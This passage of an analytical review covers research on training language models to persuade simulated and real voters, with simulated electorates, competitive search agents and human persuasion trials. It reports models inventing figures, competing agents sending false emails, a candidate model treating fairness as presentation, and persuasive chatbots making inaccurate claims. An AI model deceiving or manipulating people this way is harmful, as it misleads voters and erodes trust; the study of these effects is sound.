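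El and Zou acknowledge the difference and suggest that populist language appeals to most demographic groups, while the appeal of invented detail may depend on a worldview, which a biography supplies but a list of demographic facts does not. The finding about tone is therefore more robust than the finding about invented detail.

They also trained the models to write social media posts about news articles. Under the second version of the training, the share of Qwen's posts with figures that were not in the article rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's share fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, although its posts became more popular. With the demographic audience, the two models ended at similar rates, 4.8% and 5.7%. The audience seems to prefer a certain amount of invented detail rather than ever more of it, though two models are too few to establish this.

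Real people judged only the models' output in a third task, writing sales pitches. Thirty-eight participants compared descriptions of 49 products and preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. The simulated shoppers had preferred it 55.9% of the time. This is good evidence that GPT-4o-mini can predict which product description people like, although the significance test treats all 925 choices as independent when only 38 people made them. It is weak evidence about elections, where an opponent can point out a false claim. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrication, and that a simulated audience may prefer text in its own style.

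OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected an attempt to train GPT-4o-mini on the election task because of the task's political content. Anyone with a copy of Qwen or Llama can do the same training without a company's approval, but no independent team appears to have published a replication.

### Two drafts from one model

Both speeches came from the same biography and, during training, from the same model, although the instructions to the voters described an online election with two candidates. El and Zou kept whichever draft the voters preferred, so the model had no opponent during training. Even in the final contest, its opponent was the untrained model, which never responded.

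A rough calculation shows how much this rule can do without any rival. Let p be the share of drafts that are populist, and let w be the chance that a populist draft beats a plain one. Two populist drafts meet with probability p², and then the winner is certain to be populist. A mixed pair comes up with probability 2p(1 − p). The share of populist speeches among the winners is therefore

p² + 2p(1 − p)w.

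For Qwen, p starts at 0.267. If the model's new speeches reproduced the mix of the winners, a w of about 0.58 would be enough to produce the 30% in the table. If the voters' taste stayed the same and the researchers repeated the training on each new set of winners, the populist share would reach about 45% after five rounds and 65% after ten. El and Zou trained for only one round, so nobody knows whether the speeches would have kept changing, but a mild preference in the audience could add up to a large drift if a campaign retrained its model every week.

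The experiment includes no model trained on randomly chosen drafts, which would show how much of the change comes from fine-tuning itself, and no model trained against a rival that is also learning, which would show what competition adds. The results therefore support only the claim that selecting speeches by simulated votes makes them more populist, which is narrower than the claim in the title.

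Other work suggests that a goal can lead language models to fail even without competition. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) reports 3,600 trials in which commercial language models handled fictional corporate scenarios, and concludes that instructions to pursue profit cause the failures.

Rivals may still make models' messages worse. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), language models ran competing businesses and emailed one another. The researchers did not try to provoke bad behaviour, but 12.6% of the 2,583 emails were misaligned, mostly because they contained false claims that the sender could have checked. An agent was more likely to send a misaligned email after receiving one, and also when its stock was low. One agent's false messages may therefore encourage another's, an effect that no experiment with a single model could reveal.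 But misaligned emails became rarer as the businesses went on operating, so the agents did not make each other steadily worse. All the runs were competitive, so there is again no case without rivals for comparison.

### Training with and without rivals

The closest match to the missing control comes from web search. Publishers have long rewritten their pages to rank higher, and language models can now do this for them. *RLRF* (Mordo, Dekel and colleagues, 2025) sets up contests in which five language-model agents start from the same short document and rewrite it for 30 rounds, each aiming to rank first for one search query. The agents see the ranking but not how the ranking program works.

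Before the contests, the researchers trained one agent in one of two ways. In the version without rivals, the model wrote five variants of a document, the ranking program ranked them, and the model learned to prefer the top variant to the bottom one. This is close to El and Zou's method. In the version with rivals, five copies of the model first competed over several rounds, and the training examples came from the best and worst documents in that contest.

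The results below are for a small Mistral language model competing against four untrained opponents. An agent no better than the others would win 20% of rounds.

| What the agent sees of earlier rounds | Opponents | Trained without rivals | Trained with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole ranking | Different models | 29% | 60% |
| The whole ranking | Copies of the same model | 58% | 75% |
| Pairs of documents | Different models | 29% | 36% |
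| Pairs of documents | Copies of the same model | 29% | 71% |

Training with rivals produced a stronger competitor every time, and its advantage lasted. Against different models, the agent trained with rivals won 68% of first rounds and 66% of last rounds. The agent trained without rivals won half of the first rounds but only 22% of the last, by which time its untrained opponents had caught up. A persuader may therefore need to practise against opponents, as well as learn its audience's taste, to keep its advantage.

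The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of competition. Mordo and colleagues point out that the contests exposed the model to a wider range of rewrites, and more varied examples might have helped even if no rival had written them.

Training these agents to win did not make them less faithful to the original documents. Mordo and colleagues measured the share of sentences in each rewritten document that followed from the original. With each training method, the trained agent scored higher than the untrained one in most rounds. In a separate one-round test against documents by students, the trained agent scored 0.41, the untrained one 0.35 and the students 0.79. Larger models scored far higher without any training for the contest. Llama with 70 billion parameters matched the students, and Google's Gemma 2 with 27 billion scored 0.94. Much of the invented content in experiments with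 small models may therefore come from the models' limited ability and have little to do with the incentive to win.

That differs from what happened to the campaign speeches, plausibly because the judges were different. The ranking program rewarded similarity to a query, and the starting document was already highly relevant, so inventing things helped little. A model has a reason to write combative speeches if the simulated voters like them.

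### Copying the winner

Competing publishers mostly come to resemble one another. In Mordo and colleagues' contests, the documents grew more alike from round to round, and adding more trained agents generally increased the similarity. A single trained agent among untrained ones stood out at first because it rewrote its document more boldly, but it too settled down. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which publishers also grew more alike, as they tended to imitate documents that had previously ranked highly.

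Herding need not be bad for readers if the agents copy something useful, as they did in two of the three settings that Mordo and colleagues had people check. In those two, the relevance of the untrained agent's documents rose over the contest from 1.8 to about 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 3.

This convergence is weaker evidence about elections than it seems, because a ranking program that scores documents by their closeness to one query is like an electorate in which everyone has the same favourite position. In the spatial model, any number of competitors would converge on that position, since there are no voters anywhere else. The contests therefore cannot show whether five language models would spread out if the audience were divided, as the theory predicts for larger fields.

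Search engines sometimes also reward difference by choosing each result partly for how little it overlaps with those above it. According to Reinman and colleagues, this reduces herding, but with two widely used methods publishers may never settle on what to publish, because each change by one gives another a reason to change. They construct ranking methods that keep some variety and guarantee an equilibrium. A social network that deliberately showed users varied political messages would face the same choice between similar messages and constantly changing ones.

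Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, consider AI systems that write an answer and cite a few sources. Their publishers are points in a mathematical space and not language models. Each gains from being cited and loses by moving away from its original document:

payoff = share of citations − λ × distance from the original,

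where λ is the cost of departing from what the publisher first wanted to say. A campaign has a similar cost if its candidate is already known for certain views.

If the source closest to the answer gets all the credit, there may be no equilibrium. Suppose two publishers start from the same document. One moves slightly closer to the answer and takes all the credit, then the other moves closer still, and they continue until the credit is no longer worth another step. The loser then does best to return to its original document. With no one close behind, the winner can move back too, and the cycle repeats. Dekel and colleagues show that sharing the credit more smoothly does not guarantee stability either, though it usually led to stability in their simulations.

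In their model, the target answer can also change, because the system writes it partly from the documents it retrieves. If voters increasingly ask a chatbot about the candidates, campaigns might compete to be near an answer that their own messages helped shape.

### Candidates that choose their own platforms

None of these experiments lets a language model choose a policy and face voters who care about it. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. It simulates a society of workers and a planner that sets income tax rates. Each worker is a language model with a persona and an income modelled on US census data. In one version, the workers vote every simulated year to keep the planner or replace it with a challenger. Candidates publish their reasoning and a tax schedule before the vote. The models' parameters stay fixed, and the agents learn only from the record of earlier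 years in their prompts.

One candidate, an entrepreneur, proposed lower tax rates on middle incomes and an increase of two percentage points on income above $1 million. According to the published reasoning, this would protect the candidate's own interests while "sounding fair to the median voter". So a language model can produce the argument for converging on the median voter without being trained to, and can also treat convergence as a matter of presentation.

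With three workers, two repeatedly elected each other, and the third ended up about 25% worse off. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare rose or fell depending on who won. This turnover fits the theory of voting on several issues at once, since tax schedules with several brackets don't fall along a single line on which candidates could converge, and any schedule may lose to another. But erratic voters or poor challengers would also produce turnover. Karten and colleagues focus on welfare and do not establish whether winning platforms moved toward what the median worker wanted.

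A language model may also overshoot the views of the voter it is trying to persuade. In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026), models answered the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire with an economic and a social axis, both as a voter with a given moral outlook and as a candidate choosing the answers most likely to win that voter over. For utilitarians, who judge actions by their effect on overall welfare, the voter's answers shifted by an average of 2.8 points on each axis, while the candidate's shifted by 3.5 points on the economic axis and 4.6 on the social one.

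This is the clearest sign in these experiments of a position moving beyond the audience's own, and it occurred without training or a rival. The candidate seems to have appealed to a caricature of a utilitarian. Votes might correct this mistake if voters preferred candidates who shared their position, but they might not if the simulated voters shared the caricature.

In *ElecTwit*, Bao (2026) had two language-model candidates compete for the votes of 16 language models on an imitation of X. The simulation gave the candidates almost opposite views to keep the contest lively, so it could not show them converging. The techniques they used most included vagueness, distraction and appeals to credibility. How closely a candidate's views matched those of its voters had no noticeable connection with winning, although Bao ran only 11 simulations. If this held more widely, candidates in simulated elections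 would have hardly any reason to move toward the median voter.

No published experiment seems to have measured, round by round, how far language-model candidates are from the median voter as they pick policy positions and revise them against a rival.

### How to separate competition from optimisation

Such an experiment would be easy to build from existing parts. Four versions with the same starting model, audience and amount of training would separate the possible causes.

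| Version | The model trains on | Difference from the version above |
|---|---|---|
| A | One of its own drafts, picked at random | |
| B | The draft that the audience prefers | Selection by an audience |
| C | The draft that does best against a rival that never changes | Having a rival |
| D | The draft that does best against a rival that is also training | A rival that adapts |

El and Zou ran version B. If anger and false claims rose as much in B as in version D, competition would not be the cause, and a campaign without a serious opponent would have the same problem. If they rose much more in D, restricting one campaign would achieve little while its rivals remained unrestricted.

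Research on human candidates already makes this kind of comparison. Di Tella and colleagues studied two-round elections, including French ones, and compared opponents who barely reached the second round with those who barely missed it. A chart published by the American Economic Association shows that the leading candidate's platform moved closer to that of an opponent who had narrowly qualified. Near the cut-off, luck largely decides which opponent the leader faces, so the shift is probably a response to that opponent. With language models, researchers could assign the opponent at random.

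Testing policy positions requires a further condition, because if everyone votes and there are at most two competitors, the spatial model predicts the median in both B and D. Finding the models there would not show whether an adapting rival made a difference. In C, the model should settle right beside its fixed rival, on the side with more voters, which is close to the median only if the rival is. With five competitors, a model that improves its drafts alone, as in B, should still go to the middle, while five that adapt to one another, as in D, should spread out. Allowing voters to abstain would separate the cases further, because rewarding votes would no longer be equivalent to rewarding a lead.

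The audience's median should also be well to the left or right of the familiar political centre, so that the persuader has to find it from the votes. Language models have read about the median voter, and a model that moves to the centre may just be repeating what it has read. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026), which tests language models on Hotelling's game with locations and prices, similarly notes that a model may know that two firms should move apart but fail to work out where they should locate.

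The experiment would have to be larger than El and Zou's. For a rise in false claims from 5.7% to 7.0% to be two standard errors above zero, researchers would need about 3,000 independent speeches in each version. They would also need several training runs to check that the difference was not due to chance in a single run.

Most importantly, the simulated voters would have to treat centrist candidates roughly as people do. In *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (2026), language models simulated South Korea's 2017 presidential election. The centrist Ahn Cheol-soo got 0.9% of the simulated vote, compared with 21.4% of the real vote. Simulated voters like these would push persuaders away from the centre whether or not they had rivals.

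## How simulated voters behave, and how they differ from people

A persuader that trains on simulated votes learns what wins votes from a language model playing a voter. If simulated voters agree too readily, lean to one side or reward partisan language more than people do, the persuader will adapt to those errors. Researchers have looked for such errors by letting groups of simulated voters talk to each other, and by comparing them with the people they represent.

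### Thirty agents and two campaigns

Nasim and Fay (2026), in *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, ran 992 simulations of competing campaigns in a population of 30 agents, all running on the same language model. Each agent has a persona made up of an age band, job, location, news habit and writing style, and follows four others. In every round, it reads the current opinions of those four and rewrites its own in a short paragraph, giving some weight to its starting opinion. Nasim and Fay had to assign the starting opinions because every agent in a pilot hedged when left to choose its own. More agents started out sceptical than favourable, and the rest were undecided.

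Two more agents run the campaigns. The proponent is told to argue that a claim is true, and the challenger is told to argue that it is false. Each can make up to 250 deliveries over 25 rounds, and each delivery sends one message to one randomly chosen agent. Eight rounds without campaign messages follow, and a separate model then scores every written opinion from −1 (full rejection) to 1 (full acceptance).

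The eight claims range from false (the childhood MMR vaccine causes autism) through contested (remote work reduces productivity) to well supported (vaccination has greatly reduced child mortality). Each run with a campaign has a matching run without one that uses the same network, personas and starting opinions.

Even without a campaign, the variance of the population's opinions fell by 29% to 45% on every claim (16% to 26% in standard deviation). The average opinion also moved, by −0.15 on the autism claim and +0.15 on child mortality, although both started from the same opinions. The agents therefore drifted toward the evidence on settled questions. On the autism claim, this drift made up about two fifths of the change that someone without the matching no-campaign runs would have attributed to the two campaigns.

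Campaigns made the agents still more alike on all eight claims. Nasim and Fay explain that a campaign gives everyone the same argument, which moves those who are furthest from it the most. They also tested a population divided into one community that rejected the claim and one with mixed views. The two communities' views converged even without a campaign, and campaigns narrowed the gap further.

An audience like this would make it easier for persuaders to converge. In Lovett and Fu's model, when the audience's spread is a quarter smaller, competitors need a quarter less reach to stay together. Persuaders might therefore stay together when tested on agents that talk to each other, but separate when facing people who continue to disagree.

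### Campaigners that argued the other side

After Nasim and Fay subtracted the results of runs without campaigns, a campaign's effect depended more on the claim than on the campaigner. On child mortality, for example, the challenger was assigned to argue against vaccination's benefits but raised acceptance of them by 0.21.

Part of the explanation is that the campaign model, Claude Sonnet 5, often declined to argue its assigned side. Another model classified each message by the side it argued, without being told which campaign had sent it. On vaccines and autism, 97% of the proponent's messages argued that the claim was false, typically after a statement that the campaign would not defend it, so both campaigns were debunking the same claim. The proponent asserted that 5G networks harm health in only 7% of its messages on that topic and hedged in 55%. The challenger, assigned to oppose each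 claim, supported it in 58% of its messages on child mortality and 22% on the safety of nuclear power.

The simulated voters leaned toward the evidence too. On the mostly false claim that genetically modified food poses distinctive health risks, both campaigners argued their assigned sides in at least 76% of messages. The proponent's early gains were gone by the end, while the challenger's lasted. On the three contested claims, both campaigners also kept to their assigned sides, and each moved the population toward its side when it campaigned alone. When they competed, the shift was close to zero or fell between the results of the two solo campaigns.

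Such refusals can't be relied on to restrain campaigns. In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, played fanatics who spread stories of election fraud, and none refused. They may have complied because they were playing a character rather than defending a claim.

### A contest over timing

Nasim and Fay also varied whether each side spent its budget in the first third of the campaign, in the last third, or evenly throughout. They used the claim that economic growth can be fully decoupled from carbon emissions, on which the population drifted least when left alone.

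The proponent did best when the two sides spent at different times. It gained 0.15 by spending early against a late challenger, but only 0.06 when both spent early and 0.03 when both spent late. As a result, no pair of schedules is stable. If both sides plan to spend early, the proponent does better by switching to late. The challenger then gains by switching to late too, which gives the proponent a reason to return to early.

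When the researchers replaced the agents with simple numerical ones whose opinions shift by a fixed amount with each message, the cycle disappeared and both sides did best by waiting until the end. The cycle therefore comes from how language-model agents revise their opinions. The evidence for the cycle is moderate. Most combinations of schedules had only eight runs, and 81% of statistical resamples had no stable pair of schedules. Smaller tests on the child-mortality claim and on a divided network gave the same pattern. The instability concerns when persuaders speak and gives them no reason to say anything more extreme.

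### What makes some simulated populations polarize

Other simulated populations do move apart or move to an extreme, and in each case the design helps to explain it.

*Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100 users who read one post at a time. Recommending new connections or extra posts raised the variance of opinion from 0.64 to between 0.69 and 0.76. Some of the increase came from users reading more posts. Among runs with the same number of posts read, the variance with recommendations was only 0.68 to 0.72.

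The prompt in this simulation describes three ways to react to a post. An agent can move toward it, become more extreme after reading something it agrees with, or push back against an opposing post by moving further away. The prompt also warns the agent not to reinforce its view or push back automatically, and not to drift toward compromise. In separate tests with single posts, between 27% and 40% of agents, depending on the model, responded to an opposing post by moving further toward their own side. The researchers report no runs without these instructions, so it is unknown how much of the polarization the instructions caused. Nasim and Fay, whose simulated population converged, did not tell the model how to react to disagreement.

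In an earlier simulation by some of the same researchers, *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan, 2026), each agent reads a post and then gives a new opinion from 0 to 100, instead of choosing from a menu of reactions. The polarization comes from up to six manipulators, whose opinions the researchers fix at the two ends of the scale and who post as often as the simulation allows. The manipulators were most effective when placed in communities that already leaned their way. When they started at the extremes but could change their minds, polarization often fell back toward its level without them. Making all the other users more active also weakened the manipulators, which suggests that much of their influence came from posting often.

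Chen and colleagues build extremists into their simulation. Their population of 104 agents usually includes five, whose answers stay fixed at the end of a seven-point scale and who are instructed to recruit others. Only the extremists' story spreads through the network. In an election scenario, the ordinary agents moved about 2.7 to 2.8 points toward the extremists with three of the four models. With the fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, they moved 2.5 points in the first round but then mostly moved back, ending 0.7 points from where they began. In a financial crisis scenario, a single extremist moved the ordinary agents as much as ten did.

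The baseline for these shifts is a survey taken before the agents interacted. A run without extremists would have been a better comparison, since Nasim and Fay found that simulated populations move even when nobody is campaigning. Still, a shift of almost three points on a seven-point scale is probably too large for that movement alone to explain.

The agents that followed one fanatic were, if anything, too agreeable. Agents that readily go along with others can converge on the middle when they hear several views, but move to an extreme when they hear only one. A simulated audience that hears rival campaigns from both sides should therefore be much harder to pull to an extreme than one that hears a single campaign.

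### Simulated voters beside the people they imitate

People do not seem to change their minds as easily as simulated voters do. Nasim and Fay cite the DEBATE benchmark, which compares language models with people in multi-round discussions on more than a hundred topics. The models converged more than the people did.

*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with people more closely. In an earlier experiment, 341 people rated statements about immigration or about oil and fuel, saw other participants' ratings, and could then change their own. The researchers gave 12 language models these people's demographic details and personality scores, then took the models through the same steps.

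The models generally changed their ratings more than the people did, and followed the group more closely. Among people, the distance between their own rating and the others' average had a correlation of about 0.32 with how far they then moved. The correlation was higher for 11 of the 12 models, and averaged 0.47 among the models that do not reason at length before answering. The models matched individuals poorly even before they saw anyone else's opinion. The best model's first ratings had a correlation of only 0.31 with those of the people it represented.

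When asked whom they would like to hear from again, the models chose participants whose views were further from their own than people did. This suggests that a persuader would reach a wider range of simulated voters than of real ones.

Simulated voters can also be too partisan, depending on what the prompt tells them. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) built agents to imitate 1,186 real users of X during the 2024 US presidential election, and had each agent reply to posts that the real user had answered. Some agents received only a number for the user's political leaning, while others received the user's biography and 30 past posts.

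With only the number, DeepSeek's imitations of Republican users wrote pro-Republican replies about 45% of the time. With the past posts, they did so 95% of the time. For users with no clear leaning, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%. Several models became more consistently partisan than the people they were imitating. They also overused each side's partisan markers, with hashtags such as #MAGA appearing up to 10 to 15 times as often as in the real replies.

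Tone followed a similar pattern. About 5% of the real users' replies were toxic by a standard automatic measure. Agents that knew only a user's leaning wrote toxic replies less often than real users, but Google's models wrote them more often once they had seen the user's posts. Nudo and colleagues attribute the exaggeration to how models are trained, not to how prompts are worded. But they tried only two prompts, and both asked the model to reply "according to your profile", which could itself encourage exaggeration.

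*Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation*, the study whose simulated voters almost ignored the centrist Ahn Cheol-soo, also found the opposite error in regional strongholds, where simulated voters were far less loyal than real ones. In Daegu, a conservative city, the simulations understated the winner's share by 25 to 28 points. In 2022 the conservative candidate did 24.9 points better among men in their twenties than among women of the same age, but the best simulations produced a gap of only 6 to 7 points. Models seem to give too little weight to where people live or how old they are, and too much to their political posts.

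The study's largest error concerned moderates, who make up about 48% of South Korean voters. In the first version of the simulation, 97% of moderate agents voted for the progressive candidate. When the prompt contained only demographic details, an average of 82% did so across two models and five elections. With rewritten prompts, the figure was 59%, and the average error in candidates' vote shares was 7.1 points, compared with 36.8 for the demographic prompt. But the new prompt described moderates as having voted for both camps before and being about equally likely to choose either, so it partly supplied the answer the simulation was supposed to produce.

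The lean is sometimes to the right. For the 2025 presidential election, Alibaba's Qwen3 overstated the progressive candidate's share by 11.8 points, while EXAONE, a Korean model, overstated the conservative candidate's share by 17.2 points.

Some of these errors depend on details that a developer might not think to check. Ahn's share rose to 18.8%, close to his real result, when the researcher listed him first, described his promises as fully as those of the main candidates and presented the election as a three-way race.

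### Which way each error pushes a persuader

A partisan lean in simulated voters shifts the position a persuader aims for. Suppose real voters are evenly spread from 0 (left) to 1 (right), with 26% progressives, 48% moderates and 26% conservatives. Two candidates at equal distances from the centre should then tie. If 97% of the simulated moderates vote for the candidate on the left, that candidate gets about 73% of the vote, as though the whole electorate had moved 0.23 to the left. A persuader looking for the median of this simulated electorate would settle near 0.27, on the border between real progressives and real moderates. If 59% of the simulated moderates vote that way, it would settle near 0.46. Training on voters simulated by EXAONE might push it to the right instead.

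This error matters less when both messages come from the same candidate, as in El and Zou's experiment. A simulated voter who favours one party cannot express that by choosing between two speeches for the same person, so only a preference for one side's ideas or phrases can affect the choice.

Excess conformity has no effect if simulated voters judge alone, as they did in El and Zou's study. If they talk between rounds, the test will understate how far apart many competitors would move when persuading real people. Excess conformity could also make it more effective for a persuader to claim that everyone else already agrees, though no study here tested that.

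The drift toward evidence should discourage false claims, but only where the training of the model playing the voter covers the correct answer. That training covers the fact that vaccines do not cause autism, but not how many jobs an obscure candidate for Congress created, so El and Zou's models could make up that kind of detail at little risk.

How simulated voters influence a persuader's tone depends on whose votes it needs. In their study of recommendations, Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues added a sentence to a post in favour of remote work, saying that anyone who disagreed wasn't paying attention. Among simulated users who disagreed, the average move toward the writer's view fell from 0.23 to 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1. A persuader rewarded for winning over opponents would learn not to insult such voters.

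A persuader rewarded by its own side could learn the reverse. If simulated partisans built from real posts judge messages the way they write them, they will prefer slogans and attacks more than the people they imitate do. This is an inference, because Nudo and colleagues studied what their agents wrote, not what they chose. Such a preference also can't fully explain the populist speeches in El and Zou's experiment, because voters described only by demographic facts rewarded those too.

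## Human experiments on which messages change minds

Simulated voters rewarded El and Zou's models for populist language, but in the largest experiments so far, real people changed their minds most when a chatbot gave them a great many factual claims. A fair number of those claims were false.

### Facts in quantity

Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults each discuss a political statement with one of 19 language models. The statements covered 707 issues. Each person rated their agreement with the statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

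Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points, about a point more than the next best strategy. Moral reframing, which argues from the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic questions and personal experience, did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive, though human campaigners value both methods. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of attitude change.

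Saying more also seems to be why AI beat the human experts in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The AI moved opinion by about 14 points, compared with about 8 for elite debaters, four of them world champions. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' typing speed and message length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

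Telling a model to use facts does not always make it more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave four models the information instruction that Hackenburg and colleagues had used and found no overall benefit. With the instruction, the share of people GPT-4.1 won over fell from 17.1 to 12.7 points above the control group, while the other three models became slightly more persuasive.

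The number of claims also doesn't fully explain the gains of trained persuaders. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, having a second model pick each reply from several drafts added 2.3 points to the effect of open-source persuaders but only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims account for about 0.35 points of the gain. The chosen drafts were probably better in some other way too, possibly in tone. This matters because, of these experiments, choosing drafts by their predicted effect on listeners comes closest to El and Zou's training loop.

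### Why accuracy falls

Hackenburg and colleagues checked the claims with another language model, which they validated against professional fact-checkers, and it rated 81% of them accurate. Accuracy was lower for the most persuasive combinations. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims only 62% of the time when told to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. Choosing the most promising drafts lowered the open-source models' accuracy by another 2.2 points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a persuader combining the most effective model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points, with almost 30% of its claims inaccurate. In the average condition, the shift was 9.4 points and 16% of claims were inaccurate.

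David Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News that lies are no more compelling than the truth (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). He explained that a model pushed to keep producing facts eventually runs out of good ones. In one experiment that supports his view, the researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, and it made more false claims but persuaded people no better, and perhaps slightly worse.

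Listeners did not punish false claims either. In *AI out-persuades expert humans*, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. People were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied when a larger share of the partner's claims were false. A persuader rewarded for changing minds therefore gains from making another claim and loses almost nothing if it is false.

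Training on successful persuasion does not always reduce accuracy. Fine-tuning on persuasive dialogues raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points, but it hardly made the models more persuasive, so a campaign would have little reason to choose it over selecting drafts.

The side a model argues for also affects its accuracy. In a study published in Nature in December 2025 and described in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), Lin and colleagues had chatbots campaign for real candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. In all three countries, the chatbots supporting the right-leaning candidate made more false claims, although all had the same instruction to stick to facts. Among more than 2,300 Americans, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Donald Trump moved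 likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

Two opposing campaigns could therefore use the same model with the same instructions and get different amounts of false information. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) attribute the difference to imbalances in the models' knowledge. Gordon Pennycook, another of the researchers, compares it with the finding that right-wing social media users share more inaccurate information than left-wing users. A model trained on such material might well repeat it.

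### Anger, emotion and far-out positions

These chatbots were polite partly because Lin and colleagues told them to be positive, respectful and fact-based, and to acknowledge the other person's views (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). The experiment shows that a polite chatbot can win over opponents, but not whether a rude one would have done better.

Vargiu and Nai report that of the 27 strategies Lin and colleagues identified in the conversations, supplying facts was among the best predictors of success, while emotional appeals were rarer and less persuasive. This comparison could mislead, because the chatbots chose when to use each strategy and may have used emotional appeals with people who were already resisting. The evidence for facts is firmer, because the chatbots became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts.

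Strong language did not explain AI's advantage over human experts, since the AI used fewer intensifying words than they did. Human persuaders who relied mainly on stories, values or open questions did no better than those who relied on facts.

Sounding partisan may itself make an AI less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics by arguing for the consensus among academic economists. It persuaded people less when they thought it was politically biased. This gives a persuader a reason to sound neutral, whatever position it is arguing for.

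None of these experiments let a model choose its own position. For the first part of their study, Hackenburg and colleagues picked stances with moderate public support so that opinion could move in either direction. The experiments therefore did not test whether an extreme position helps or hurts a persuader, but the results suggest how the choice of reward would matter.

In Hackenburg and colleagues' average condition, people who initially disagreed moved 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 points overall, partly because people who already agree have less room to move. Suppose a persuader can argue for one of two policies. It can raise its listeners' rating of the first from 70 to 75 out of 100, or their rating of the second from 30 to 45. If its reward is attitude change, it should argue for the second policy, which gains 15 points instead of 5, but if its reward is final agreement, it should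 argue for the first.

So rewarding a persuader for changing minds could draw it away from its audience's views, while rewarding it for votes would draw it toward them. Most campaigns would avoid this by fixing the position in advance. But a developer might use attitude change as a stand-in for votes, because it is easy to measure after a ten-minute chat. If the developer also let the persuader choose which policy to argue for, this would reward unpopular positions.

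### From attitudes to actions

Campaigns also want people to sign petitions, donate and vote. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask British adults to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

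This experiment compared eight strategies, all of which had a clear effect. One of them, emotional activation, used vivid imagery and talk of injustice to arouse empathy and moral outrage.

| Strategy | Increase in petition signing |
|---|---|
| All techniques, with the model free to choose | 23.7 points |
| Making a concrete plan to act | 21.2 points |
| Building up from small commitments | 20.6 points |
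| Emotional activation and three others | between 16.2 and 20.6 points |
| Facts about the issue | 16.2 points |

Presenting facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the least effective way to get signatures. A persuader rewarded for signatures would have less reason to make many claims, and perhaps a little more reason to try outrage. The incentive to use outrage looks weak, since getting people to plan when and how they would act worked at least as well.

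A strategy's effect on attitudes was almost uncorrelated with its effect on signing (0.18 across eight strategies, and 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment). But with only eight strategies, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The evidence that information helps one outcome more than the other is stronger than the evidence that the two are unrelated.

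Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not already supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who had. A persuader rewarded for getting people to act would therefore learn mostly from its own supporters, the group whose turnout draws candidates apart in Wolf and Meir's model. The petitions were fixed, so nobody has tested whether these supporters would respond even better to a more extreme demand.

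Some kinds of information do prompt action. In the last experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans*, the AI explained what a donation to Save the Children would achieve. This raised giving by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with a conversation about something else. Professional canvassers who had worked for a firm that raised money for the same charity raised giving by about 7 pence.

### When people hear both sides

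In nearly all of these experiments, each person heard only one persuader. The classic research on competing messages involved no AI. In 2007 the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman gave people one or more arguments about a plan to limit urban growth, or about a hate group's right to hold a rally. Opposing arguments of similar strength largely cancelled out, leaving people close to where their own values would have put them. A strong argument beat a weak one even when people heard the weak one more often. When Chong and Druckman later spread the arguments over days or weeks, most people gave more weight to the one they had heard last.

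"Strong" arguments here are ones that other people had found convincing, which are not necessarily true or moderate. If this finding carries over to AI, a campaign cannot win just by repeating a poor message many times, and two equally capable campaigns may mostly neutralise each other. Nasim and Fay's simulated voters behaved similarly on contested claims.

The closest test with two opposed AI persuaders and a human audience concerns facts rather than policies. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose 68 judges from 650 online candidates. Half accepted mainstream science on COVID-19 and half were sceptical of it. Each judge decided whether a claim about the disease was true, questioned either one AI adviser or two AI debaters on opposite sides, and then decided again. The single adviser argued for the correct answer about half the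 time.

Dividing the single-adviser sessions by whether the adviser was right shows what a rival changes.

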